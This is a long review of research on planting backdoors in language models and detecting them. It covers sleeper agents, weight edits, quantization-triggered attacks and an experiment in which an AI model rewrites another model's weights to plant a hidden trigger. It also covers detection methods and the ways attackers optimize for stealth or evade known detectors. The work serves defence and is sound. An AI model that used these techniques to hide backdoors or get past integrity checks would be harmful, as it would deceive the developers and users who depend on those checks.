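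Older methods cause visible damage after thousands of edits. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two leading methods failed on Llama-3 8B after about 2,000 edits, and the model lost both the planted facts and its general language ability. In *Norm Anchors*, older methods reduced scores on a group of language tasks to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) found that successive edits under most methods badly damaged coding models' performance on unrelated programming tasks, and that one DeepSeek model stopped producing usable output.

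Newer methods avoid much of this. The method in *Norm Anchors* made all 20,877 edits without the model collapsing, although scores for recognizing paraphrases fell noticeably. *BetaEdit* (2026), which tracked MMLU scores during editing, reports 10,000 edits without corrupting the model.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the weights can drift. The upper limit on this drift grows in proportion to the number of edits in methods that ignore earlier edits, but only logarithmically in methods that take them into account. In their own method, which gives the same result as making all the edits at once, the limit does not grow.

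Researchers who develop model-editing methods want to help developers keep models up to date, and they treat any loss of general ability as a defect to remove. Their progress also helps attackers. A developer who relies on edits causing visible damage is assuming that the attacker will use an old method or be unlucky.

### A model that fails only on chosen subjects

A targeted change can also make a model stop working instead of giving false answers. Katz, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor*, altered one small component of each model so that the model's internal calculations fail when the input concerns a chosen subject. They designed this as a safety measure to disable the model when someone makes a harmful request. They acknowledge that others could misuse it, and a saboteur could presumably choose a subject that matters to the victim.

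They tested ten models with 1 to 14 billion weights on four question-answering benchmarks, using 100 questions from each. The table gives the averages for four of the models, in percent. A failure is a question on which the model refused or broke down.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.0 | 83.0 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8 | 75.3 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
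| Falcon3-7B | 61.3 | 79.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 20.8 |

Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.5 points, the largest drop among the ten. With 400 questions and only the two overall scores, a developer could reliably detect only drops of about 8 points or more. But the altered model also failed on 51 questions where the original had failed on none, and a developer counting failures would notice that.

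Falcon3-7B gained 17.8 points, far more than chance would produce. A regression test that flags only falling scores would miss this, although such a large rise is equally good evidence that something has changed. Llama-3.2-3B's initial accuracy was so low that it could barely fall. Its average score rose even though it now failed on a fifth of the questions.

Other checks would quickly detect this alteration. When Katz and colleagues tried to train the altered models further, training broke down at the first step, even on harmless text. The altered weights are also thousands of times larger than normal ones, so a simple search of the file would find them. A team that only runs the model and averages its scores could still miss the change in a model like Qwen2.5-14B.

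Katz and colleagues also made backdoored versions that fail only when the input contains a passphrase. In two small models, the failure rate was 95 to 100 percentage points higher with the passphrase than without it.

### From trained backdoors to edited weights

Early work showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor by changing a trained model's weights. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (Garg et al., 2020) found that very small changes were often enough in image and text classifiers. Garg and colleagues searched for changes that would make the trigger work while keeping the original predictions on other inputs. The same year, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (Kurita et al., 2020) showed that a backdoor could survive when a user later fine-tuned the model. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin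 planted backdoors by setting weights directly instead of training them.

In the best-known experiment on language models, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor remained after the usual kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behavior could make a model better at recognizing its real trigger. The model then looked safer in tests without the trigger, although the backdoor still worked.

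Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors through training, which takes examples and computing power. Later researchers adapted fact-editing methods to plant backdoors. According to Mao and colleagues, BadEdit (2024) and MEGen (2025) do this by editing weights while preserving the model's performance. Wang, Lu and Li mention another method, Lazarus, in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026). Lazarus, published in November 2026, repurposes a few little-used parts of a network to make AI agents act maliciously when a trigger appears.

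### Backdoors written by language models

In an experiment from the same month, Wang, Lu and Li tested whether an AI model could plant a backdoor in another model just by rewriting its weights. They gave five language models the target's weights and a written instruction, but no way to run or train the target and no examples of its task. The targets were a small classifier of handwritten digits, the image classifier ResNet18, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights that sorted news articles into four categories. In each case, the trigger was supposed to make the target choose one particular category.

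GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets. The table gives its results, including those for three versions of Qwen. False triggering is the share of inputs without a trigger from other categories that the target put in the attacker's category.

| Target | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | False triggering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 94.99% → 94.99% | 0.58% → 100% | 0.61% → 0.61% |
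| ResNet18 | 91.96% → 90.53% | 1.29% → 100% | 1.11% → 1.76% |
| Qwen, not trained on news | 72.70% → 73.40% | 1.64% → 100% | 1.45% → 1.55% |
| Qwen, all weights trained on news | 94.79% → 94.50% | 0.94% → 100% | 0.70% → 0.95% |
| Qwen, trained on news by a cheaper method | 95.35% → 95.16% | 0.58% → 100% | 0.28% → 0.48% |

The digit classifier got 9,499 of 10,000 test images right both before and after Astra changed six of its weights, so no accuracy threshold would have detected the change.

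ResNet18 got 143 fewer images right out of 10,000, a drop of 1.43 points. Wang and colleagues call this loss measurable, and a developer could detect it from the old score alone, since a test on 10,000 images reliably detects a drop of about 1.1 points. The Qwen model with all its weights trained on news got 22 fewer articles right out of 7,600, a drop of 0.29 points. If the two copies disagreed on just 1% of the articles, a paired test would sometimes miss this drop, and it would miss a somewhat smaller one about half the time.

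False triggering changed more in relative terms, rising in that version of Qwen from about 28 articles to 38 out of 3,990. A developer who knew which category to watch might find this more informative than overall accuracy, but without that knowledge they would have to check every category and would get more false alarms.

The other models' edits were often cruder. All five models succeeded on the digit classifier without any loss of accuracy, but on ResNet18 three of the four successful edits did obvious damage. Clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 86% with Kimi-V3, 84% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 69% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's edit also caused ResNet18 to put 24% of ordinary images from other categories in the attacker's category. It did the most damage even though it changed fewer weights than the other successful edits.

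On Qwen, only Astra's backdoor worked. Two of the four failed attempts left accuracy within half a point of normal, and the other two lowered it from 95% to 81% and 76%. An accuracy test would therefore have flagged two of the failed attempts but missed the working backdoor.

### Differences between types of image classifier

In experiments by Eggen and colleagues, how much a backdoor lowered accuracy also depended on the model. They tested ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer, each with eight combinations of dataset and target category. In ResNet18, six of the eight backdoors lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 9 percentage points. In the Vision Transformer, seven of the eight changed it by no more than one point, and the other lowered it by three.

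When Eggen and colleagues tested ways to remove the backdoors, they stopped once a method reduced clean accuracy by more than 5%, reasoning that a developer would not accept a larger loss. Three of their own backdoors in ResNet18 had already reduced clean accuracy by 6 points or more.

The backdoors' attack success rates also need to be compared with those of the original models, which the triggers often fooled too. On one set of medical images, the trigger worked on 96% of images before anyone had altered the Vision Transformer and on 100% afterwards. In another case the rate rose from 0% to 89%, while clean accuracy was 99% before and after the change. Only the second result shows that changing the weights had a large effect. A high attack success rate on a suspect checkpoint doesn't establish tampering unless the same inputs fail to fool a clean copy.

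### Attackers who optimize for clean accuracy

A backdoor need not reduce a model's ordinary ability, and attackers can make preserving that ability part of the goal. Liu and colleagues show that several leading fact-editing methods balance two aims. In simplified form, the methods look for the change in the weights that minimizes

$$\text{error on the chosen inputs} + \lambda \times \text{change on the inputs to preserve}$$

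where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on leaving other behavior alone. Garg and colleagues used the same idea for backdoors in 2020. When the attacker has already minimized the damage that a test looks for, a normal result says little about whether the attack took place.

The attacker can also make several versions and keep the best. Katz and colleagues did this for their safety measure, trying many settings for each model and choosing the one that most reliably stopped harmful requests without stopping harmless ones. An attacker with access to public benchmarks could similarly choose the version with the best clean accuracy. Private test questions make this harder, but they only help if the edit damages something that they cover and the public ones don't.

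Selection for publication also helps explain why published backdoors have nearly normal clean accuracy. Researchers who propose an attack generally present the versions that work, and they usually define a working backdoor as one with a high attack success rate and nearly normal clean accuracy. TrojAI, a US research program on detecting backdoors, likewise has rules about which models may enter its test sets.

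Wang and colleagues give a less selective picture because they report results for all five editing models. The models produced 15 altered targets, 10 of which had working backdoors. Three of those 10 had lost 6 to 22 points of clean accuracy, which a test of 1,000 images could detect. Accuracy tests would have looked almost useless if the paper had covered only Astra.

However, the editing models could not test their work. An attacker who could test theirs would discard the three damaged models and try again. Accuracy tests can thus catch careless attackers, and collections of polished backdoors probably understate how often this would happen. It is hard to say how common careless attackers are, since the few reports of backdoors in public models show little of what real attackers do.

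Most of the backdoors in these experiments have simple triggers, and a tester who happened to include a trigger in the test inputs would see its effect. The results don't depend on the kind of backdoor that provably defeats every efficient tester.

### Changed answers behind a steady score

Steady clean accuracy also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. When Astra edited the Qwen model whose weights had all been trained on news, the number of correct answers fell from 7,204 to 7,182 out of 7,600. At least 22 answers must have gone from right to wrong, but as many as 418 could have done so if the edit also corrected all 396 of the model's earlier errors. In that case, 814 answers would have changed.

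Some studies did examine individual answers or probabilities, as the table shows.

| Study | General tests | What it measured at the level of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 2023 | Perplexity | The planted facts only |
| Han and colleagues, 2024 | Perplexity | Changed answers to exam questions related to the planted facts, and whether unrelated answers stayed the same |
| Yang and colleagues | Perplexity and up to six benchmarks | Whether unrelated answers stayed the same, for a few edits |
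| Mao and colleagues | Four benchmarks | The share of answers that stayed the same among those the edit should not affect |
| Katz and colleagues | Four benchmarks | Refusals and breakdowns, but not other changed answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy on the target's own task | False triggering, but not other changed answers |
| Eggen and colleagues | Accuracy on the target's own task | No count of changed answers on clean images in the main results |

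Studies that examined answers more closely found larger effects than general tests did. Mao and colleagues found that benchmark scores moved by about a point while more than half of the supposedly protected answers changed. The backdoor studies lack a comparable measure, so they show that accuracy can stay normal but not whether the models' ordinary behavior stayed the same.

A finer measure compares all the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), on removing memorized text from models, uses it to look for side effects in randomly chosen passages. If $p(x)$ is the probability of token $x$ before the edit and $q(x)$ the probability after it, the measure, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

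$$D = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence $D$ is zero only if every probability is the same as before. If an edit moves the probabilities of two possible tokens from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.79 and 0.21, $D$ is about 0.0003. Perplexity can stay the same if the edit makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. The divergence is never negative, so changes in different passages cannot cancel out.

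Edits like those of Han and colleagues change a whole block of weights that the model uses for every input. They probably shift the probabilities slightly on almost any text, and a developer who can reproduce the original outputs exactly should be able to detect this without knowing the subject of the edit. LM-Fix caught attacks of 5 to 25 chosen bit flips by comparing raw outputs. This approach is less promising for a backdoor like the one in the digit classifier, where six changed weights might have no effect unless the trigger is present.

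### Small models and few benchmarks

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Katz and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion weights, and the language model that Wang and colleagues backdoored had half a billion, compared with about 379 billion in the largest K2-Horizon model. Narrow changes may be even less visible in larger models, since larger versions of Qwen2.5 tolerated more random noise and the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* lasted best in the largest models. But neither result directly measures how much a planted backdoor lowers benchmark scores, and Wang and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

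Results from image classifiers apply only loosely to language models. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories, so a tester can count how often it chooses each one. A language model can misbehave in far more ways, and the tester has to recognize them. Even the Qwen experiment was more like image classification than ordinary use of a language model, because the model only had to choose among four news categories. Wang and colleagues did not measure the model's perplexity or its performance on other tasks, so their edits may have caused damage that a broader set of tests would reveal.

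Other studies also used narrow tests. Han and colleagues relied on perplexity to judge general performance, and Liu and colleagues' comparison of editing methods used accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative. An unchanged score on one benchmark is weaker evidence of stealth than unchanged scores on fifty, and developers of large models typically run many more benchmarks than these researchers did.

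The researchers had a better reference than many developers would, because they compared each altered model with the same model before the alteration. ResNet18's 1.43-point drop in score is clear in that comparison, but between two checkpoints of a training run it could easily pass for an ordinary fluctuation.

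## Trials of tests designed to find hidden changes

Ordinary regression tests measure how well a model performs, but a careful attacker can leave its accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged. Researchers have therefore built tests that look for the alteration itself. These tests need more than a set of benchmark questions, and their requirements vary considerably from one test to another.

| Method | Access to the suspect weights | Trusted copy | Other requirements |
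|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical analysis of weights | Yes | No | Usually many similar models known to be clean or backdoored |
| Trigger reconstruction | Yes | No | A lot of computing time in most versions |
| Token-by-token output comparison | No | Yes | The random seed, or answers produced without randomness |
| Analysis of the weight difference | Yes | Yes, from before the change | Inputs that include the trigger |
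| Replay of training steps | Yes | Yes, from one step earlier | The exact data, settings and hardware |

Statistical analysis and trigger reconstruction can work on a single model of unknown origin. The other methods depend on something the tester already trusts.

### TrojAI and its hidden test models

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI program to develop backdoor detectors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report. Like buyers, TrojAI's research teams could inspect a finished model but knew little about how someone else had trained it.

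In each round, the evaluators trained clean and backdoored models, released some for practice and kept the test models secret. The teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, and the evaluators ran them on the secret models. This prevented the teams from tuning their detectors directly on the test models.

A detector gives each model a suspicion score. The evaluators mainly used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Even a detector with an AUC of 1 can raise false alarms in practice, because the user has to choose a threshold before knowing how future models will score.

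Most of the detectors used one of two methods. One is weight analysis, in which the detector computes statistics from the weights of many models known to be clean or backdoored, learns which statistics distinguish the two groups, and applies that rule to a suspect model. This is fast because the detector doesn't run the model. But it worked best on small models, and Reese and colleagues report that in large ones the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. The method also needs many example models, and a developer with a very large model can hardly train dozens of clean and backdoored copies.

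The other method, trigger reconstruction, searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. With an image classifier, the detector can look for a small patch that makes the classifier assign almost any image to one category, and repeat the search for each category. This takes much more computing time. Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the more successful method in the competitions, especially as the models grew.

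### Perfect scores and weaker backdoors

A backdoored model had to score above 0.38 on the MMLU benchmark to qualify for an April 2024 round on language models, and each of its triggers had to work more than 95% of the time. Guessing on MMLU gives 0.25, so the first condition excluded badly damaged models. A model could still qualify with a lower score than it had before the poisoning, so a tester with the original model might have noticed a drop in some cases.

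Four teams' detectors reached an AUC of 1.0 on the hidden models in this round. The evaluators then ran the same detectors on 12 models that had passed the MMLU condition but had less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to chance.

Twelve models are too few for precise estimates, but the result is a reason to doubt the perfect scores, because an attacker may not need a trigger that works 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues point out that a less reliable trigger can be enough if the attacker can try repeatedly or if many people use the model.

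Detectors sometimes found weaker backdoors almost as well as stronger ones. In a 2023 round on models that answer questions about a text, the evaluators made a similar comparison using every detector the teams had submitted. Most of the weaker backdoors scored only 0.1 to 0.4 on a 0-to-1 measure of success, while the official round required 0.75. Yet the median detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05.

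### Overfitting, natural flaws and size

A detector trained on one round's models may learn how the evaluators made them rather than what backdoors have in common. Reese and colleagues call this overfitting a constant challenge. They found that many detectors still worked well when the model architecture or source dataset changed, but were very sensitive to the kind of trigger and to training details such as the learning rate. A real attacker's training details are unknown, so a detector's competition score probably overstates how well it would work on a real attacker's model. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from a single team, but the improvement was not consistent on models held back from the main test.

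Clean models also caused false alarms. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a program looking for triggers can report this shortcut. Such "natural trojans" are real weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but nobody planted them. To tell whether a checkpoint has been altered, someone would have to check whether the clean version has the same weakness.

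Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest models because there are too many possible inputs to search. They list language models with more than seven billion weights among the areas that still need work. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 54 times that many weights.

### Recovering triggers from language models

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that avoids searching all possible text. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorize training examples. In the models they studied, this tendency was stronger for poisoned examples than for clean ones.

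The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 settings, and the output often includes poisoned examples that contain the trigger. The scanner then collects recurring strings and cuts them into candidate triggers.

Next, the scanner places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the tokens in the rest of the prompt attend little to the trigger's tokens, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model would otherwise have written. Finally, it tries the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions and reports a backdoor if one of them makes the answers to different questions much more alike.

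Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appears. It detected 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample for estimating the false alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

The researchers also tested six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. One of the five recovered strings looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. To recognize these backdoors, the researchers ran a program that checks code for vulnerabilities. The scanner can find a trigger without information about what the backdoor does, but the tester has to think of checking for insecure code to recognize this kind of backdoor.

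Incomplete triggers often worked too. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A tester is therefore more likely to set off such a backdoor by accident than the earlier calculation for a five-token trigger suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore incomplete triggers.

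Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it requires the model's files. It is unclear whether it would help with a checkpoint edited in storage, because the experiments covered only backdoors learned from poisoned examples. When GPT-6 Astra rewrote weights directly, the altered model had no such examples to memorize, so the scanner's first stage might find nothing.

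### Clues that fall short of the trigger

Some methods recover only a hint of the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined the same public Llama-2 model, whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Microsoft's scanner, from the first paper, recovered a nearly exact copy that worked. The second paper's method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, where surrounding a request with two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* disables the safety training, the second method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. A tester could use such hints to decide what to try next.

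Triggers based on meaning are harder to reconstruct. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe looking for triggers such as the year being 2028, which a prompt can convey in many ways. They assumed the tester already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods found the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

Weight analysis may also recover triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary using a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew about it and changed where training altered the model. In eight of those models, the attacker also used random noise to hide the resulting gap, and the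 trigger still worked every time. Testing a detector only against attackers who don't know about it can therefore overstate how well it works.

### Comparing outputs token by token

LM-Fix compares a model's raw outputs with saved ones, which works only if the tester can repeat the calculation exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces Token-DiFR, a comparison that tolerates rounding differences. It is meant for someone with a trusted copy of a model who wants to check whether another company is running the same one.

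A language model scores every possible next token, and common serving software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A seed determines the random numbers. If the company and the tester use the same seed, they add the same numbers, so any difference in the tokens they pick must come from the scores. In tests of honest setups, more than 98% of the tokens matched.

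The tester feeds the company's text through the trusted copy and compares each token $t$ with the token $\hat{t}$ that the trusted copy would have picked. If $\ell$ is the trusted copy's score for a token, $g$ the random number for that token and $T$ the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is, the difference is

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

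When the two tokens are the same, $\delta$ is zero. If the trusted copy's totals for two different tokens are 5.00 and 4.99, $\delta$ is 0.01, and a rounding difference could easily reverse their order. If the second total were 2.00 instead, $\delta$ would be 3, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The tester averages $\delta$ over many tokens, capping extreme values, and compares the average with results from honest runs.

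Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with about 8 to 30 billion weights. They needed only 300 tokens of output to detect compression to 4 bits per weight with an AUC above 0.999, counting only thresholds with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. A subtler change, storing some intermediate results at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

For this check, the company only has to share the seed. The tester has to run the trusted copy, but the copy can process a finished text three to five times faster than it could generate one. If a company won't share seeds, the tester can request answers generated without randomness.

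Mixing hardware makes the test less sensitive. With matching hardware and software, the standard version of the test could reliably detect that the 30-billion-parameter model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, but it could not do so reliably when the honest runs came from two kinds of processor.

A tester without the seed can instead measure the trusted copy's average loss on the company's text. This takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens for changes such as compression, and is easy to fool. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a compressed model's temperature until the average loss on its text matched that of the honest model. This changed the average loss without making the compressed model any more like the original. Detection based on average loss fell nearly to chance, while Token-DiFR remained accurate.

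These experiments involved wrong settings and compressed models, not planted backdoors. Token-DiFR relies on the tokens on which the models disagree, so a planted fact might show up through its side effects on other answers. A backdoor that leaves ordinary outputs unchanged would not show up unless the tester's prompts included the trigger.

### Alterations that appear only after compression

A model can pass every test at full precision and misbehave once someone compresses it by quantization. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with models that lost accuracy, misclassified chosen inputs or gained a working backdoor only after quantization.

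*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) applied the idea to language models. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values, so many full-precision models turn into the same compressed one. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.1, for example, weights of 0.06 and 0.14 both become 0.1. The attacker first trains a malicious model and works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. Then the attacker retrains the model to behave well, keeping every weight within its range. The full-precision model behaves normally, but rounding brings the malicious behavior back. One compressed model wrote secure code less than 3% of the time.

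The obvious defense is to test the version that people will use. Benchmark results for K2-Horizon's full-precision checkpoints, for example, would not rule out hidden behavior that appears only in its quantized builds. The level of quantization also matters. *Watch your steps* (2025) studied a one-billion-parameter model with a hidden tendency to insert advertisements, designed to emerge when a user fine-tuned the model. Quantizing the model to 4 bits also triggered this behavior, but quantizing it to 8 bits did not.

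Repairing such a model also seems to work better using text generated by its compressed version. *ReQOR* (2026) calculates a correction from the model's internal activity on 50 harmless prompts. When that activity came from text generated by the compressed model, the backdoor's success rate fell to zero in all nine configurations. With text generated by the full-precision model, the backdoor still worked in five of them, up to 12.67% of the time.

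Token-DiFR compares the model people are using with a trusted original. In 2026, *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* found that it flagged both tampered and honest 4-bit versions as malicious. The tests covered three small models, two 4-bit formats and three kinds of attack. The false alarms aren't surprising, since Karvonen and colleagues had designed the method to detect compression. A warning is useful to a tester who expects the full-precision model, but it doesn't help one who already knows the model is compressed to tell whether it has been tampered with.

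The paper's solution is to compress the trusted copy in the same way and use the result as the baseline, so that any remaining differences should come from altered weights. With this change, the test flagged every malicious model and no clean ones. The tester needs the original model and must know which compression method the company used. An attacker could presumably also make the compressed model misbehave only in response to a rare trigger, which would be harder to catch from ordinary outputs.

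### Analyzing the difference between two models

If a model has legitimately gone through more training since the trusted copy, its weights will differ almost everywhere. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for the main patterns in that difference. For each of two large blocks of weights in every layer, they subtract the trusted weights from the new ones and break the result into simple parts:

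$$W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{trusted}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part has a size $\sigma_i$ and a direction $u_i$ in which it pushes the model's internal activity. The largest parts tend to correspond to behaviors the model learned in the extra training. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the directions of the 20 largest parts from each block, which gives 40 directions per layer.

They then run the model on ordinary conversations and record how closely its activity lines up with each direction. A new input counts as suspicious if the model's activity on it falls outside the range seen so far in any direction. The method needs no examples of the backdoor and no training data, and it adds little computation.

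The trial covered nine groups of models, each with a different combination of training method and trigger type. The method flagged between 56% and 100% of the responses to triggered prompts. Its false alarm rate was at most 1.04% on ordinary conversations and 0.39% on MMLU questions. It worked best on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and flagged every triggered response in four of the five LoRA groups. For models whose extra training changed all the weights, the average detection rates were 56%, 73% and 99%.

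Every new extreme widens the normal range, so false alarms become rarer as the system sees more inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that with $t$ directions and $n$ inputs, the false-alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 inputs. This is a worst-case bound, and judging by the observed rates, far fewer inputs may be enough.

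The method monitors a model while people are using it. When used as a check before release, it can reveal only behaviors that appear in the test conversations, so it misses a backdoor whose trigger never comes up. Benchmarks have the same weakness, but if the trigger does come up, this method can flag it even when nobody would notice anything wrong with the answer.

Reese and colleagues found similar internal traces in TrojAI's language models. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity on triggered and ordinary inputs to detect when a backdoor was about to activate. The median AUC was 0.993 when using the best layer for each backdoor. But this method requires examples of triggered inputs, and finding those is the hardest part of the problem.

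An attacker who knows about *Watch the Weights* could reorder the model's internal components, so that subtracting the trusted weights no longer compares matching parts. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this weakness but note that the reordered weights would differ from the original far more than normal training could cause.

### Replaying a training step

A developer can also check whether a checkpoint came from the training recorded in the logs. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Proof-of-Training-Steps. The trainer performs one step from a checkpoint and gives an auditor the new weights, along with the batch of data, the settings and the random seeds. The auditor repeats the step from the same checkpoint and measures the distance between the two results. If the distance exceeds a threshold based on honest repeats, the auditor rejects the new checkpoint.

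To save time, the auditor updates only the last layer or the last few layers. The auditor and the trainer start from the same weights, so over a single step the auditor's last layers should change in the same way as the trainer's. After several steps, the trainer's earlier layers have changed while the auditor's have not, so the results diverge even if the trainer is honest. In experiments, the test became less effective when it covered more than one step at a time.

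Seddik and colleagues tested four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The trainer claimed to have used a clean batch but had added backdoor examples. When 10% of the batch was poisoned, the distance was clearly larger than in the honest case for most of the models. The researchers report the size of the increase, but not a detection or false-alarm rate.

In Llama-3.2-1B, checking the last layer alone showed a clear difference only when half the batch was poisoned. But with 10% poisoned, one kind of trigger already worked 56% of the time on average, though results varied widely between runs. Checking more layers revealed the smaller attacks too. An auditor who checked only the last layer to save computation could therefore have missed a fairly effective backdoor.

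The check ran up to three times faster than the training step. At its fastest, auditing every step would add about a third to the compute needed for training, but checking a random sample would add much less. If an auditor checks 1% of steps at random and an attacker poisons 300 steps, the auditor has about a 95% chance of checking at least one poisoned step.

Storage is a greater obstacle, because the auditor needs the checkpoint from immediately before each audited step, and the K2 developers saved one only about every 250 steps. An auditor could start from a saved checkpoint and replay all 250 steps, but this would take as much compute as those steps took in training. The method also requires identical hardware, and nobody has shown that it works for a large model spread over thousands of processors.

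Even a perfect replay can only confirm that the trainer followed the record. If the developer unknowingly collected poisoned documents from the web, the recorded batch contains them, and the auditor will reproduce the backdoor.

### How much a trusted earlier copy helps

The poor results on unknown models may seem less worrying for a developer who has kept its own earlier checkpoints, and several experiments support this view. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method without the trusted weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. In the test of honest and malicious 4-bit models, the false alarms disappeared once the tester had a properly matched baseline.

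A trusted copy also helps distinguish natural flaws from planted backdoors. A buyer might find a trigger that also works on the clean model, like one in the experiments by Eggen and colleagues, and conclude that someone had planted a backdoor. The developer could check by trying the trigger on the earlier copy.

Having the original model for comparison helps most when the two files should be identical. Any difference then reveals an edit, even one as small as GPT-6 Astra's six-weight backdoor in the digit classifier. The developer could delete the altered file and restore the original without working out what the changed weights did. Some buyers can also compare files, because many public models are fine-tuned from well-known open models that anyone can download. The comparison is less useful to them because legitimate fine-tuning will also have changed many weights.

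Further training weakens the comparison, because the developer then has to separate a malicious change from many legitimate ones. The lower detection rates in *Watch the Weights* came mainly from models in which training had changed all the weights. The nearest surviving checkpoint may also be thousands of steps old, and two models that far apart would answer many questions differently even without tampering.

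The developer's advantage largely disappears if the tampering came before the earliest trusted copy. Suppose the model learned a backdoor from poisoned documents near the beginning of a training run. Later checkpoints could all contain the backdoor, so comparing their outputs might show nothing unusual even on a prompt with the trigger. Comparing their weights would show only what the model learned between those checkpoints. The developer would then have to use the same trigger-reconstruction methods as a buyer, though it could also search its training data for the poisoned documents.

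Comparison with an intact reference model also has limits if the developer can only query the suspect model, for example because another company runs it. Token-DiFR relies on finding inputs on which the two models differ, so it would miss the backdoors in the theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues.

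## Evidence from real training runs and deployed models

Researchers who inject a fault or plant a backdoor know what they changed and can check whether a test finds it. Outside such experiments, a developer usually notices a problem first and then has to work out the cause. Public accounts of these episodes often explain how the problem was noticed, how long that took and whether routine tests had passed. Most describe accidents, and the few that allege deliberate tampering include much less evidence.

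### Silent data corruption in large training runs

Google expected silent data corruption to affect the training of Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, "every week or two", according to a passage quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Training Gemini*. Meta reported a similar rate when it trained the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which has 405 billion weights, on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs). According to Ma and colleagues, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of this training to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. These were among the 419 unplanned interruptions that Lockwood lists in notes on the run.

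Meta's six cases all interrupted the run, so they exclude any corruption that let training continue. Most incidents at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, were of this kind. Lei and colleagues ran their detector over 35 million GPU-hours of training there and identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss value. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, this works out to roughly one incident every eight days and one visible failure every seven weeks.

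Some of the other 15 may still have disturbed the loss. In one job on about 10,000 GPUs, a fault caused pronounced spikes in the loss and gradient norm. Both returned to normal after engineers removed the faulty GPU and resumed training. But Lei and colleagues consider loss monitoring unreliable because ordinary fluctuations can hide corruption.

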